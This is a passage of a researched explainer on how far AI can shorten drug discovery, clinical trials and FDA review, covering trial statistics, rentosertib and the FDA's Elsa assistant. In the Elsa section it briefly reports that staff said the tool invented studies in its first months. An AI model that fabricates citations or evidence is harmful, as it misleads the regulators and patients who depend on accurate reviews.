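A regulator also needs to know whether the drug hurts people, and a large benefit does little to speed that up. Suppose a harm strikes a fraction p of patients. The chance that one patient escapes it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients in a trial escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If that chance is only 5%, a trial without a single case rules out a harm that common with 95% confidence. This happens when np is about 3, so the trial needs

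n = 3 ÷ p

people, none of whom suffers the harm. Ruling out a harm that strikes one person in 100 takes 300 people, one in 1,000 takes 3,000, and one in 10,000 takes 30,000. How well the drug works does not enter into it.

ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995) is a guideline agreed between regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States for drugs that treat non-life-threatening conditions long term. Under the guideline, companies should normally give the drug to about 1,500 people in all, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%. If none of the full 1,500 has one, the rate is probably no higher than one in 500.

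Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000. Regulators have to find those after approval, which is one reason the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) says monitoring must continue however much the application relies on AI.

Adding volunteers can shorten the search for harms that appear early, but not for those that appear late. Treating 1,200 people for a month gives as many patient-months as treating 100 people for a year, but it cannot reveal a harm that begins in the sixth month. According to ICH, most side effects first occur within the first few months, so it accepts as few as 100 people treated for the full year. It asks for more people or longer follow-up if animal studies or experience with similar drugs suggest a late harm. It may also ask for more when the drug's benefit is small, so a very good drug may avoid some extra testing.

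Under this guideline, Amodei's figure of one year is too short for a pill that people will take for years. In the United States and Japan, the company must submit the 12-month data before approval, and those 12 months can't start until it has set up a trial and enrolled patients. A year is more plausible for a vaccine or a short course of treatment, or for a fatal disease, where the guideline doesn't apply.

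The rule of three also covers only the easiest case, a harm that nobody would suffer without the drug. Older women have strokes anyway, so a trial has to compare the two arms to find out whether a drug causes more of them, and that again requires hundreds of events.

The American company Merck developed odanacatib for osteoporosis, and in the LOFT trial the drug roughly halved fractures of the hip and spine. A drug that effective should pass quickly, but 187 of the 8,043 women who took it had a stroke, compared with 137 of the 8,028 on placebo, according to Medical Dialogues' *Odanacatib reduces fracture risk but increases stroke risk in postmenopausal women*. The hazard ratio was 1.37, and The Hospitalist gives its 95% confidence interval as 1.10 to 1.71. Merck weighed the benefit against the risk and abandoned the drug, according to McClung, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2019) in *Odanacatib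 for the treatment of postmenopausal osteoporosis*.

Schoenfeld's formula also applies to harms. Detecting a hazard ratio of 1.37 with 80% power requires about 317 strokes, and the women in LOFT and its extension had 324. If those strokes were spread over about four years, a seven-month trial of 10,000 women would have recorded around 30. That trial would have proved that the drug prevents fractures but almost certainly would not have detected the increased risk of stroke.

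A trial can be too small to show whether a drug causes rare harms, as happened with romosozumab, another osteoporosis drug. In one trial of 4,093 women, 50 of those who took it had a serious heart or circulation problem in the first year, compared with 39 on an older drug. A larger trial, with 7,180 women, found no such difference, according to *Cardiovascular Outcomes Following Therapeutic Sclerostin Inhibition Compared With Alternative Anabolic Therapies*. *Sclerostin and Cardiovascular Disease* points out that the first trial was too small to study rare harms, so the difference may be chance. The question remained open even though the two trials included more than 11,000 women.

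### Better drugs and faster trials

Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, accuses Amodei of confusing a trial's success rate with its speed. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying in a podcast interview that trials might take one year. The transcript published by the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, shows that Patel supposed the one-year figure. Amodei said only that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The criticism is still fair, because Amodei's own essay also mentions about a year per drug.

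According to Teslo, most AI work in biology tries to raise the success rate. A trial's speed depends on other things, such as how long it takes to recruit 1,000 patients at ten sites. Teslo thinks speed is largely independent of how confident anyone is in the drug.

A trial can be smaller if the drug has a larger effect, but not just because the company is more confident that the drug works. If AI made a company 95% sure that its drug cuts fractures by 20%, the trial would still need to record 844 fractures. If AI found a drug that cuts fractures by half, the trial would need only 88. Better drug design would therefore shorten trials if it produced stronger drugs, which is what Amodei has in mind, but not if it only reduced the number of failures.

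Teslo also distinguishes trials that validate a drug from trials that teach researchers how the drug and the disease behave in the human body. Large Phase III trials mainly validate, while small early ones mainly teach. Teslo uses this distinction to answer the objection that regulators could treat the trial as a formality if drugs almost never failed. AI systems in drug development learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which are often poor guides to people. To make nearly certain predictions about a drug, they would need far more data from early trials, which also take time. Each round of better predictions would have to wait for the round of trials before it.

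This part of the argument seems strong for diseases that researchers understand poorly, but it would be weaker for those with a good animal model. Osteoporosis trials are among the slowest of all, even though the disease has such a model. When researchers remove a rat's ovaries, the rat loses bone much as women do after menopause. The model predicts human responses to drugs so well that, according to Teslo, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases.

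Only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Teslo blames the size of the trials. Fractures are infrequent and depend on falls and age as well as bone strength, so a Phase III trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. The two romosozumab trials were smaller, so the enrolment range is better read as the upper end. Even so, a leader of the project to replace fractures as the endpoint said that new treatments had become "just not feasible" for companies, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*.

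Cost is probably only part of the explanation. Cheap generic drugs for osteoporosis already exist, which lowers what a company can earn from a new one. They also make trials harder, because a new drug tested against an effective old one will show a smaller difference than it would against a placebo, and proving a smaller difference requires recording more fractures. Teslo does have evidence from cancer research that long trials discourage investors. A 2015 study estimated that bringing a cancer treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7% to 23%.

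In December 2025, after a 12-year campaign by researchers, the FDA agreed to accept hip bone density in place of fractures as the endpoint in trials of osteoporosis drugs. Companies will no longer have to follow thousands of women until a few hundred fractures occur. Trials will still take at least two years, because bone takes time to grow and the new endpoint is the change in density after 24 months.

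## Has AI shortened drug development so far?

Companies that use AI say it has shortened the search for new molecules. There is little evidence yet that it has shortened human trials, or that drugs found with AI are more likely to work.

### The search for a molecule

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, a protein that researchers think drives a disease. It ends with a candidate, a molecule promising enough for the laboratory and animal safety tests that come before human trials. The best-known AI example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a deadly scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design the molecule. Insilico's own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that getting from target to candidate took roughly 18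 months. Santoro (2026) gives the cost as about $2.6 million.

The time saved depends on the industry standard used for comparison. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years and Santoro gives four to six, so the saving could be from one and a half to four and a half years. This is also a single project, and companies have little reason to publicise their slow ones.

In November 2026 Reuters reported that AI had let some of the largest drug companies produce new molecules and get them into trials in as little as half the time. The story, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), relies on statements by scientists at seven companies, and three of them gave figures for time.

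| Company | What its scientists reported | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Novartis | Three years cut to between 18 months and two years | Average time from project start to candidate |
| Novo Nordisk | About eight cycles of eight weeks cut to three cycles of four weeks | Designing, making and testing versions of a molecule |
| Sanofi | At least a year saved | One asthma drug, lunsekimig, which skipped a dose-selection study |
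| Sanofi | 20–25% less time within two years, perhaps half within five | A forecast for early discovery |

The Novartis figure, a reduction of between a third and a half, is the only one that covers most of the period Reuters described. Novo Nordisk's reduction is larger, from 64 weeks to 12 if the cycles run one after another, but it covers only one part of discovery. The companies used different starting points, and the Reuters story includes no comparison with similar projects run without AI. The headline of 凤凰网's Chinese account, *十年磨一药被砍到两年，制药业迎来AI风暴* (2026), describes ten years of drug development cut to two, which none of the companies claimed.

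Some of the saving may come from easier projects, because teams that work on familiar targets start with more data. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a set of notes from the AI drug company insitro, cites an industry analysis in which the number of new targets entering development fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. A saving of a year or more is still plausible, because the Novartis figure is an average rather than a hand-picked success.

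### Which drugs count as AI-discovered?

Rentosertib meets the strictest definition of an AI-discovered drug. In *AI Meets IPF*, its developers call its Phase II study the first trial of a drug that AI designed to act on a target that AI identified. AI contributed less to other drugs. Takeda already had the molecule REC-4881, and the American company Recursion licensed it after AI suggested using it against an inherited disease that causes hundreds or thousands of polyps in the bowel. *Computer-aided drug discovery* lists any programme in which AI helped with early discovery or optimisation, but warns against treating the list as evidence that AI improves success rates.

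Counts of AI drug candidates therefore vary. One research team counted 129 at 69 companies in March 2026, while IntuitionLabs cites a count of more than 173 programmes in early 2026. The team's count had risen about 10% from about 117 eight months earlier, so faster discovery had not yet led to a large increase in new drugs entering trials. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor on the team, expects a sharp increase within three years. He doesn't expect regulators to approve these drugs any sooner than others, because human trials and reviews will still delay them.

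The more loosely "AI drug" is defined, the harder it becomes to tell whether AI helps. An AstraZeneca executive told Reuters that the company uses AI in every part of discovery and development. If any use of AI counts, all of AstraZeneca's new drugs are AI drugs, and the company has no new drugs developed without AI to compare them with.

Whether any AI-discovered drug is on the market also depends on the definition. Under the strict definition, there was almost certainly none as of December 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes rentosertib's Phase III trial, which began in September, as the first for any drug developed with generative AI. Santoro wrote earlier in the year that AI discovery had produced no approved medicines. Under a very loose definition, an AI-discovered drug might have reached the market years ago. Jack Scannell, a biotech founder who studies the industry's productivity,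 told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that researchers had long used earlier generations of similar computational tools.

### Results in patients

Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known early analysis in 2024, for the Boston Consulting Group. By Santoro's account, it covered about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached human trials. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in Phase I, compared with a historical norm of about half, but only about 40% did in Phase II, a typical rate. Assuming typical results in Phase III as well, they estimated that a drug's chance of reaching the market would roughly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%.

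The Phase I advantage may be smaller than it looks. FDA's rough figure for the Phase I pass rate of all drugs is 70%, not 50%, and IQVIA's more recent figure for AI-enabled programmes at small companies was 75%. Phase I mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that the drugs will help patients.

The Phase II figure is uncertain for a different reason, which is the small sample. Even if all two dozen molecules had finished Phase II, a 40% success rate would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%, a range that includes both a large improvement and a decline.

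Several prominent candidates have since failed. Recursion's lead drug, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Recursion dropped it in 2025. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

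Other results are more encouraging. In an unfinished trial of REC-4881, the median patient's polyp burden fell by 43% over three months, and most patients still showed reductions 12 weeks after they stopped taking the drug, according to PharmaVoice. The trial should finish in 2027.

Merck and Moderna have gone further, with a cancer treatment that uses AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour. They have announced that a Phase III trial of the treatment, given alongside the existing drug Keytruda, met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning or spreading. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) call this the most notable late-stage use of AI, but see it more as a way of making decisions for individual patients than as a new way of developing drugs.

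### Rentosertib's trials

Insilico first tested rentosertib on 78 healthy people. The next trial, an early Phase II study, enrolled 71 IPF patients at 22 Chinese centres, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account by PUMCH, the Peking hospital whose doctors ran the trial. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how researchers randomly assigned the patients to four groups of about 18. One group took a placebo and the others took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients kept taking their usual medicines.

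The trial's main purpose was to check safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6), according to AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. The difference of about 119 ml would matter to patients if it is real. But combining the two intervals gives a range for the difference of slightly below zero to about 250 ml, so chance could explain it. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three groups given the drug, which makes it more likely that luck played a part.

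Seven patients in that group had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo. *TechBio 3.0* reports that none of the seven cases was related to the treatment, but groups of 18 are too small to establish whether the drug raised the risk of such events. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop taking the drug.

The Phase III trial should give a much clearer answer. It will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). If enrolment takes 16.3 months, the 2025 average for trials in general, the last patient will finish treatment around January 2029. The trial would then take about 28 months, ten months longer than it took to discover the drug.

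### Faster discovery or better odds?

A 2026 Perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, led by the drug-discovery researcher Andreas Bender, called the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Co-author David Shaywitz summarises the article in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026). The team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages of development, and found that raising clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect. Yet much AI work focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, because there is plenty of data for that task. Databases list more than a million such molecules with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market.

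A simple calculation shows the difference between saving time and improving the odds. Deep Phenotype gives standard durations of 12 months for preclinical work, 18 months for phase 1 trials, 30 months each for phases 2 and 3, and 18 months from application to launch. Adding Novartis's old average of three years for discovery brings the total to 12 years.

Deep Phenotype cites a study of over 21,000 compounds, which estimated that 13.8% of drugs entering Phase I win approval. If 40% pass Phase II, the combined pass rate for the other stages must be 34.5%, because 0.40 × 0.345 = 0.138. If that combined rate stayed the same, raising the Phase II rate to 60% would raise the overall approval rate to 20.7% (0.60 × 0.345 = 0.207).

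| | Years from project start to launch | Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase I | Drugs entering Phase I per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12.0 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| Preclinical stage halved, from 12 months to 6 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| Discovery and preclinical stages both halved | 10.0 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| Phase II success raised from 40% to 60% | 12.0 | 20.7 | 4.8 |

Halving the time spent on all the early work brings the same number of successful drugs to patients two years sooner, while the higher Phase II success rate produces 50% more approved drugs on the original schedule. The 50% figure assumes the extra drugs do as well in Phase III as the others. They would if they were better drugs, but probably not if the company had just made Phase II easier to pass.

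Faster discovery could also lead to more approvals if chemists used the time saved to start more projects. With twice as many candidates, a company could expect twice as many approvals a year but would need twice as many trials. By Santoro's figures, a Phase I trial costs about $4 million on average, a Phase II trial $13 million and a Phase III trial $20 million, often far more. With better odds in Phase II, the company would get 50% more approvals from the same number of Phase I and II trials, and would need more trials only in Phase III.

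Deep Phenotype estimates that AI could remove 11–17% of the 108 months between choosing a candidate and launching the drug. Nearly all of the saving would come from running trials more efficiently. The estimate, which is insitro's own, assumes that AI cannot shorten the 54 months of treating and observing patients or the 16 months of regulatory review. Foundayo's early approval suggests that the assumption about review may be too pessimistic, though AI was not the stated reason for that approval.

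### Why the odds are hard to improve

Most drugs that fail do so because they don't work well enough. Deep Phenotype cites a study of 640 new drugs that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008. Just over half failed, 57% of those because of inadequate efficacy and 17% because of safety. Chemists had more success with poor absorption and similar problems, which caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000, after companies began screening for them early. Efficacy failures did not become rarer over the same period.

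Daphne Koller, insitro's founder, argues that AI is now repeating this pattern. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* summarises her view as a warning against building "better keys" for the "wrong locks". A molecule designed by AI can fit its target well and still not help patients if the target doesn't drive their disease. Koller thinks researchers have measured too little human biology for AI to work out which targets drive disease.

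Deep Phenotype estimates that switching off each human gene in turn, in each of a few hundred cell types, would take about ten million experiments. Researchers have tested roughly 10,000 such changes, in fewer than a hundred kinds of cell, almost all of them laboratory cell lines. Animals can't always fill this gap. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes in human patients.

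Koller's second argument, about slow feedback, resembles Teslo's point that predictions can improve only after each round of trials. An AI that writes programs can test its code immediately, but one that designs drugs gets few chances to learn from its mistakes.

Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, because insitro sells an approach based on understanding disease biology. But the evidence that better targets raise success rates is strong. Drugs are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence links their target to the disease. AstraZeneca raised the share of its candidates that completed Phase III from 4% to 19% after it became stricter about choosing targets, doses and patients. Some of that rise may have had other causes, but it suggests a company can substantially improve its odds of success without a complete map of human biology.

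Scannell makes a related argument about predictive validity, which is how well results in cells or animals forecast results in people. In 2012 he named the long decline in new drugs per billion dollars of research "Eroom's law", a reversal of Moore's law of computing progress, with "Moore" spelled backwards. The number halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall, and has stayed about flat since. It fell even as DNA sequencing and many other research tools became far more efficient. Scannell partly blames tougher regulation and competition from good older drugs, among other things, but he also thinks companies ran more and more tests on cell and animal models that predicted human results poorly.

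According to Scannell, raising the correlation between a model and human results by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing a hundred times more compounds. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 compounds and picks the one with the best score. If scores and human results follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the expected benefit of picking the winner is

benefit = ρ × m

where m is the expected top score, in standard deviations above the average. For 100 compounds m is about 2.5, and for 10,000 it is about 3.85. With a correlation of 0.2, testing 100 compounds gives a benefit of 0.50 and testing 10,000 gives 0.77. Keeping to 100 compounds but raising the correlation to 0.3 gives 0.75, almost as much. The trade is less favourable for better models. One with a correlation of 0.5 would have to reach 0.77 to match a hundredfold increase in testing.

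AI can therefore help a great deal by improving the models or by running more tests on models that are already good. Scannell says that feeding it data from poor models only produces wrong answers faster.

### Are these results already out of date?

Optimists reply that the drugs now producing trial results were designed with older AI. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* points out that a company can't change a drug's molecule once trials begin, and puts the average length of the trials at 10.5 years. Insilico had designed rentosertib by February 2023, when the FDA granted it a special status for rare-disease drugs, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Poor Phase II results for drugs designed years ago are therefore weak evidence of what current AI can do, and so are the good Phase I results.

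Bender's team answers that many AI proponents had promised meaningfully shorter timelines, as Primack and Rychlewski report. That is a fair criticism of the promises, but it doesn't show that newer AI will fail too. Koller's argument is a better answer, because even a much more capable AI can't learn from measurements that nobody has made. Such an AI might still find useful patterns in existing data or choose better experiments. Shaywitz accepts that a pattern can sometimes predict how patients will respond before anyone can explain it.

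Trials will take years to test these possibilities. If a team started a project in December 2026 with the AI available then and had a candidate in 18 months, the preclinical work and first two trial phases would take another five years at the standard durations. The team would learn whether its drug had passed Phase II around mid-2033.

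## Can AI shorten a drug regulator's review?

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission twice, before it first tests a drug in people and before it sells the drug. AI can help reviewers read faster both times. But review takes up a small part of a drug's development time, and the FDA usually decides on an application when the deadline arrives, however fast its staff can read.

### The review clocks

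The first time limit is the 30 days the FDA has to review an investigational new drug application (IND). If the FDA puts the trial on hold, it aims to reply within 30 days of receiving the company's response.

Reviewers have longer to decide whether a drug may go on sale. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists deadlines that the agency accepted in return for fees from drug companies. For a drug with a new active ingredient, reviewers first have 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. They then have ten months for a standard application, or six for a priority one, which is usually for a drug that would be a major advance against a serious disease. The FDA has promised to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications.

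The table compares the review clocks with the time drug development takes, which is 10 to 15 years according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*.

| Submission | Time allowed for review | Share of 10–15 years |
|---|---|---|
| IND | 30 days | Less than 1% |
| Priority application for a new drug | 8 months | 4–7% |
| Standard application for a new drug | 12 months | 7–10% |

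By Amdahl's law, even an instant standard review would make the whole process at most 1.1 times faster.

Approvals tend to come at the deadline. The median time to approve a priority application was 8.0 months in every year from 2021 to 2025, though the figures for 2023 to 2025 are estimates. For standard applications it was about 12 months, except in 2023, when it rose to 15, partly because many drugs received three-month extensions. Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* explains that the FDA may add three months when a company makes a major change to its application. If AI let reviewers finish a standard application in nine months, patients would get the drug sooner only if the FDA approved it before the deadline. The FDA did approve Foundayo early, in 71 days.

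### Waiting for the company

The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications from fiscal 2024 in the first round of review. If it turns an application down, the review clock stops while the company fixes the problems. A major resubmission starts a new six-month clock. Published approval times for drugs approved after a resubmission combine the agency's time with the company's.

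If a company takes six months to fix a standard application, approval takes 24 months, of which the FDA uses 18. AI that halved the FDA's time would save nine months, but AI that found the problem before the company first applied would save 12. If all of the other 32% of standard applications went through such a second round, avoiding it would save an average of almost four months across all standard applications. The real saving would be smaller, because some applications fail for lack of good evidence, which checking documents can't supply.

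Companies also account for much of the delay before the first trial. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the plan for reforming early trials from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, reports that companies take 380 days on average from requesting a meeting about a planned IND to filing it. It also reports that after the FDA's 30-day review, ethics review and hospital contracts can take up to 13 more months. If those steps took the full 13 months, the FDA's review would be about 4% of the total time.

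### When too many applications arrive

Review can also slow down because of congestion. In the simplest model of a queue, one team handles applications one at a time. They arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. If the team can complete μ applications a year and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision, in years, is

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

If a team can review 100 applications a year and receives 80, the mean time to finish one is a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days. If it receives 95, the mean is a fifth of a year, or 73 days. A 19% rise in applications therefore makes each one take four times as long. The work on each still averages less than four days, and the rest is waiting. With 80 applications, the team has a fifth of its time free and can catch up after a busy month. With 95, it has little free time, so backlogs last. If 100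 or more arrived every year, the backlog would keep growing.

A small gain in productivity can therefore help a lot when a team is nearly full. If AI raised the team's capacity from 100 to 110 applications a year, the mean time with 95 arrivals would fall from 73 days to 24. If staff losses cut capacity from 100 to 85, the mean time with 80 arrivals would rise from 18 days to 73.

The FDA's deadlines encourage staff to put applications ahead of other work, so delays should appear first in tasks with less at stake. There is some sign of this. The agency met its deadline for 95% of priority and 93% of standard applications for new drugs from fiscal 2024, but it scheduled only 80% of "Type B" meetings on time, against a goal of 90%. These include the meetings companies request before filing an investigational new drug application (IND), so a late one can delay a trial.

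A large increase in AI-designed drugs could make congestion worse, but it had not reached the final review stage by 2025. Companies filed 157 original applications in fiscal 2025, up from 129 the year before but within the range of 129 to 175 a year since 2016. Of the 157, 75 were for drugs with new active ingredients or for biological products, compared with 83 in 2020. Requests to change how companies make approved drugs grew more. The FDA received 1,667 that needed its approval in advance, a third more than the average for the previous five years.

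The evidence from earlier stages is weaker. The FDA's drug centre handled 600 more trial protocols in 2025 than in 2024, according to OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025*. Requests for one type of very early advice meeting rose from 181 to 217, but the FDA introduced these meetings only in 2023, so companies may still be learning to use them. These figures don't show whether AI caused either increase.

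If AI increased the number of drug candidates, the FDA's IND reviewers would see the increase first. At the durations used earlier for Phases I to III, a drug takes six and a half years from the start of Phase I to reach a marketing application. If twice as many drugs entered Phase I in 2027 and the usual share succeeded, marketing applications would double in about 2033 or 2034. The FDA would have time to hire reviewers for those applications, but much less time to prepare for the extra INDs. AI that drafts documents for companies could also increase the number or length of submissions.

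So far the agency has been losing staff. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, its drug centre lost 746 people and gained six, while its biological products centre lost 194 and gained four, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. The agency also filled only 24 of the review posts it had promised the industry, compared with 100 the year before. Even so, it met its deadlines on all 22 of the fiscal 2025 new-drug applications it had decided by September 2025. Another 47 were still under review, so it was too early to see the full effect of the departures.

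### The FDA's own AI

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Its early tasks included summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing trial protocols and choosing which factories or other sites to inspect first (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). Initially, staff had to find documents and upload them to Elsa themselves.

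In May 2026 the agency released Elsa 4.0 and connected it to HALO, a platform that brings together more than 40 data systems. Reviewers can now use Elsa to search the agency's records, draw charts, write documents and make scanned files searchable. This could save a lot of searching. In Athni's example, someone reviewing a new implant would otherwise have to look through several databases for earlier submissions, trial results and safety reports.

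Neither Athni nor the FDA announcement of Elsa 4.0 reports a measured time saving. Approval times don't show one either, but those figures end only four months after Elsa's launch. Reviews tend to last until the deadline, so meetings held on schedule might be a better early sign of any benefit.

FDA staff said Elsa invented studies in its first months, and the commissioner acknowledged the problem, according to PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025). One user told RAPS (2025), a membership society for regulatory professionals, that they probably saw fewer mistakes because they had Elsa work from documents they uploaded. HALO should reduce errors for the same reason, and the agency has since switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. The 2025 errors are therefore weak evidence about how accurate Elsa is now.

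People still make the decisions. Elsa's users are told that it is not a "decision maker" and that human experts must decide all regulatory outcomes and enforcement actions. The FDA says staff also check the system's inputs and outputs. This checking limits the time saved and requires experienced people, whom the agency has been losing. Athni warns that an error in shared data could spread through a whole review, and that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may become worse at spotting mistakes.

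### Reforming early trials

HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026 because companies were moving early trials to China and Australia. Much of the program addresses work that companies do because they are unsure what the FDA wants. For example, some submit more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps, when the FDA asks only for enough to cover a short Phase I trial. The FDA (2026) forecasts that clearer rules could save six to 12 months, though companies that already submit only what they need would save little.

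The plan would also cut some animal tests. Companies have usually tested small-molecule drugs for toxicity in two animal species, but the FDA now says one species or a non-animal method may sometimes be enough. The FDA is also considering a rule that would have one ethics board review a trial for all participating hospitals, instead of dozens of boards checking the same protocol.

The most ambitious part is the Expedited IND Pilot. A "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a firm that runs trials, advises a company on its animal studies, manufacturing and trial plan. The FDA comments on each part as it becomes ready, instead of settling everything in one meeting. The institution also helps to arrange ethics review and hospital contracts, so that the trial can start soon after the FDA allows it. The FDA wants to find out whether this leads to fewer holds, shorter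 reviews and earlier trials, according to its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). The FDA alone still decides whether a trial may begin.

The 30-day review period stays the same. According to Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, FDA officials acknowledged that they could save only a limited amount of time in that period, and that some of the biggest savings might come from ethics review and contracts. Wicks also asks whether the extra conversations will reduce reviewers' work or just move it earlier.

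In *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), the National Center for Health Research opposes the original proposal for the pilot, although it sees some value in bringing companies and research institutions together. *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry groups asked for a clearer account of the institutions' role. Companies are expected to pay the institutions directly after the pilot, which would give the institutions a reason to please the companies they advise. The FDA proposes conflict-of-interest checks. The MRCT Center (2026), which works on clinical trial policy, urged the FDA to treat the first group as a stress test and measure the results. The FDA (2026) announced the final design in September and took applications until 30 October, so there are no results yet.

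### Australia and China

In Australia, most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. The committee reviews the science as well as the ethics. The regulator receives a notification and can still inspect or stop a trial. HHS says Australian trials can start less than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol. Teslo estimates that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as US sites, but the estimate comes from informal interviews.

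China requires permission to start a trial, but it makes companies commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying. Getting permission takes an average of 220 days from requesting a meeting in China and 380 in the United States, according to figures from Makary, then FDA commissioner, cited in Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). The comparison is rough because HHS gives the same 380 days for the time up to filing, which excludes the FDA's review.

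The trials themselves are also faster in China. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says Phase I trials may take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. The first figure is an upper limit and the second seems to be typical, but Clinical Trials Arena reports a similar gap between averages, with 17 months or more in the United States and seven in China. Recruitment, administration and the kinds of trial that companies run probably explain most of the difference, because it is too large to come from how fast people's bodies process drugs. Some of the speed may come with weaker oversight and quality control, which HHS notes is the case for certain trials of advanced therapies that China lets researchers start with more flexibility.

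Cooley, a law firm, argues that no amount of AI within the FDA's existing process could close the gap. This is mostly right, although by HHS's figures much of the delay occurs at companies and hospitals, where AI might help people prepare submissions and contracts. The table shows which gains come from AI and which from changed procedure.

| Change | Possible saving | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
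| Clearer data rules for an IND | 6–12 months, by the FDA's forecast | Procedure |
| Ethics review and contracts alongside the IND | Part of a wait of up to 13 months | Procedure |
| FDA comments before filing | Fewer holds, and perhaps part of the 30 days | Procedure |
| Priority programme used for Foundayo | 294 days for that drug | Procedure |
| Elsa and HALO | No published measurement | AI |

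### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices can improve their software many times a year, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new review. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will test each change and what results the change must achieve, and assesses the risks. The company can then release any update that follows the plan without another review.

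Suppose a company retrains software that looks for strokes on brain scans every six months, and each review takes three months. Over five years, the company would need ten reviews, and every improvement would reach hospitals three months late. With an approved plan for these updates, the company could avoid all ten reviews. But it would still need a new review for the software to look for tumours as well, because the plan wouldn't cover that use.

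This works because a company can test new software on stored scans within days and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. The same approach would not work for a drug, because changing its molecule makes it a new drug that needs its own trials.

### Should review be faster?

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by delaying or rejecting a good one. The second mistake is harder to see. Patients injured by an approved drug may be able to show what happened to them, but it is rarely clear which patients would have lived if a drug had arrived four months earlier. Critics of slow review argue that this difference makes regulators too cautious.

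Suppose a good drug would save 100 lives a month, and a bad one would kill 5,000 people before the regulator withdrew it. Four more months of review would mean 400 deaths that a good drug could have prevented, so the extra review saves lives on balance only if it has at least a 7% chance of exposing a bad drug. If a good drug would save only ten lives a month, a chance of just under 1% is enough. This is a good argument for giving urgent drugs priority, but also for taking longer over drugs that add little to existing treatments.

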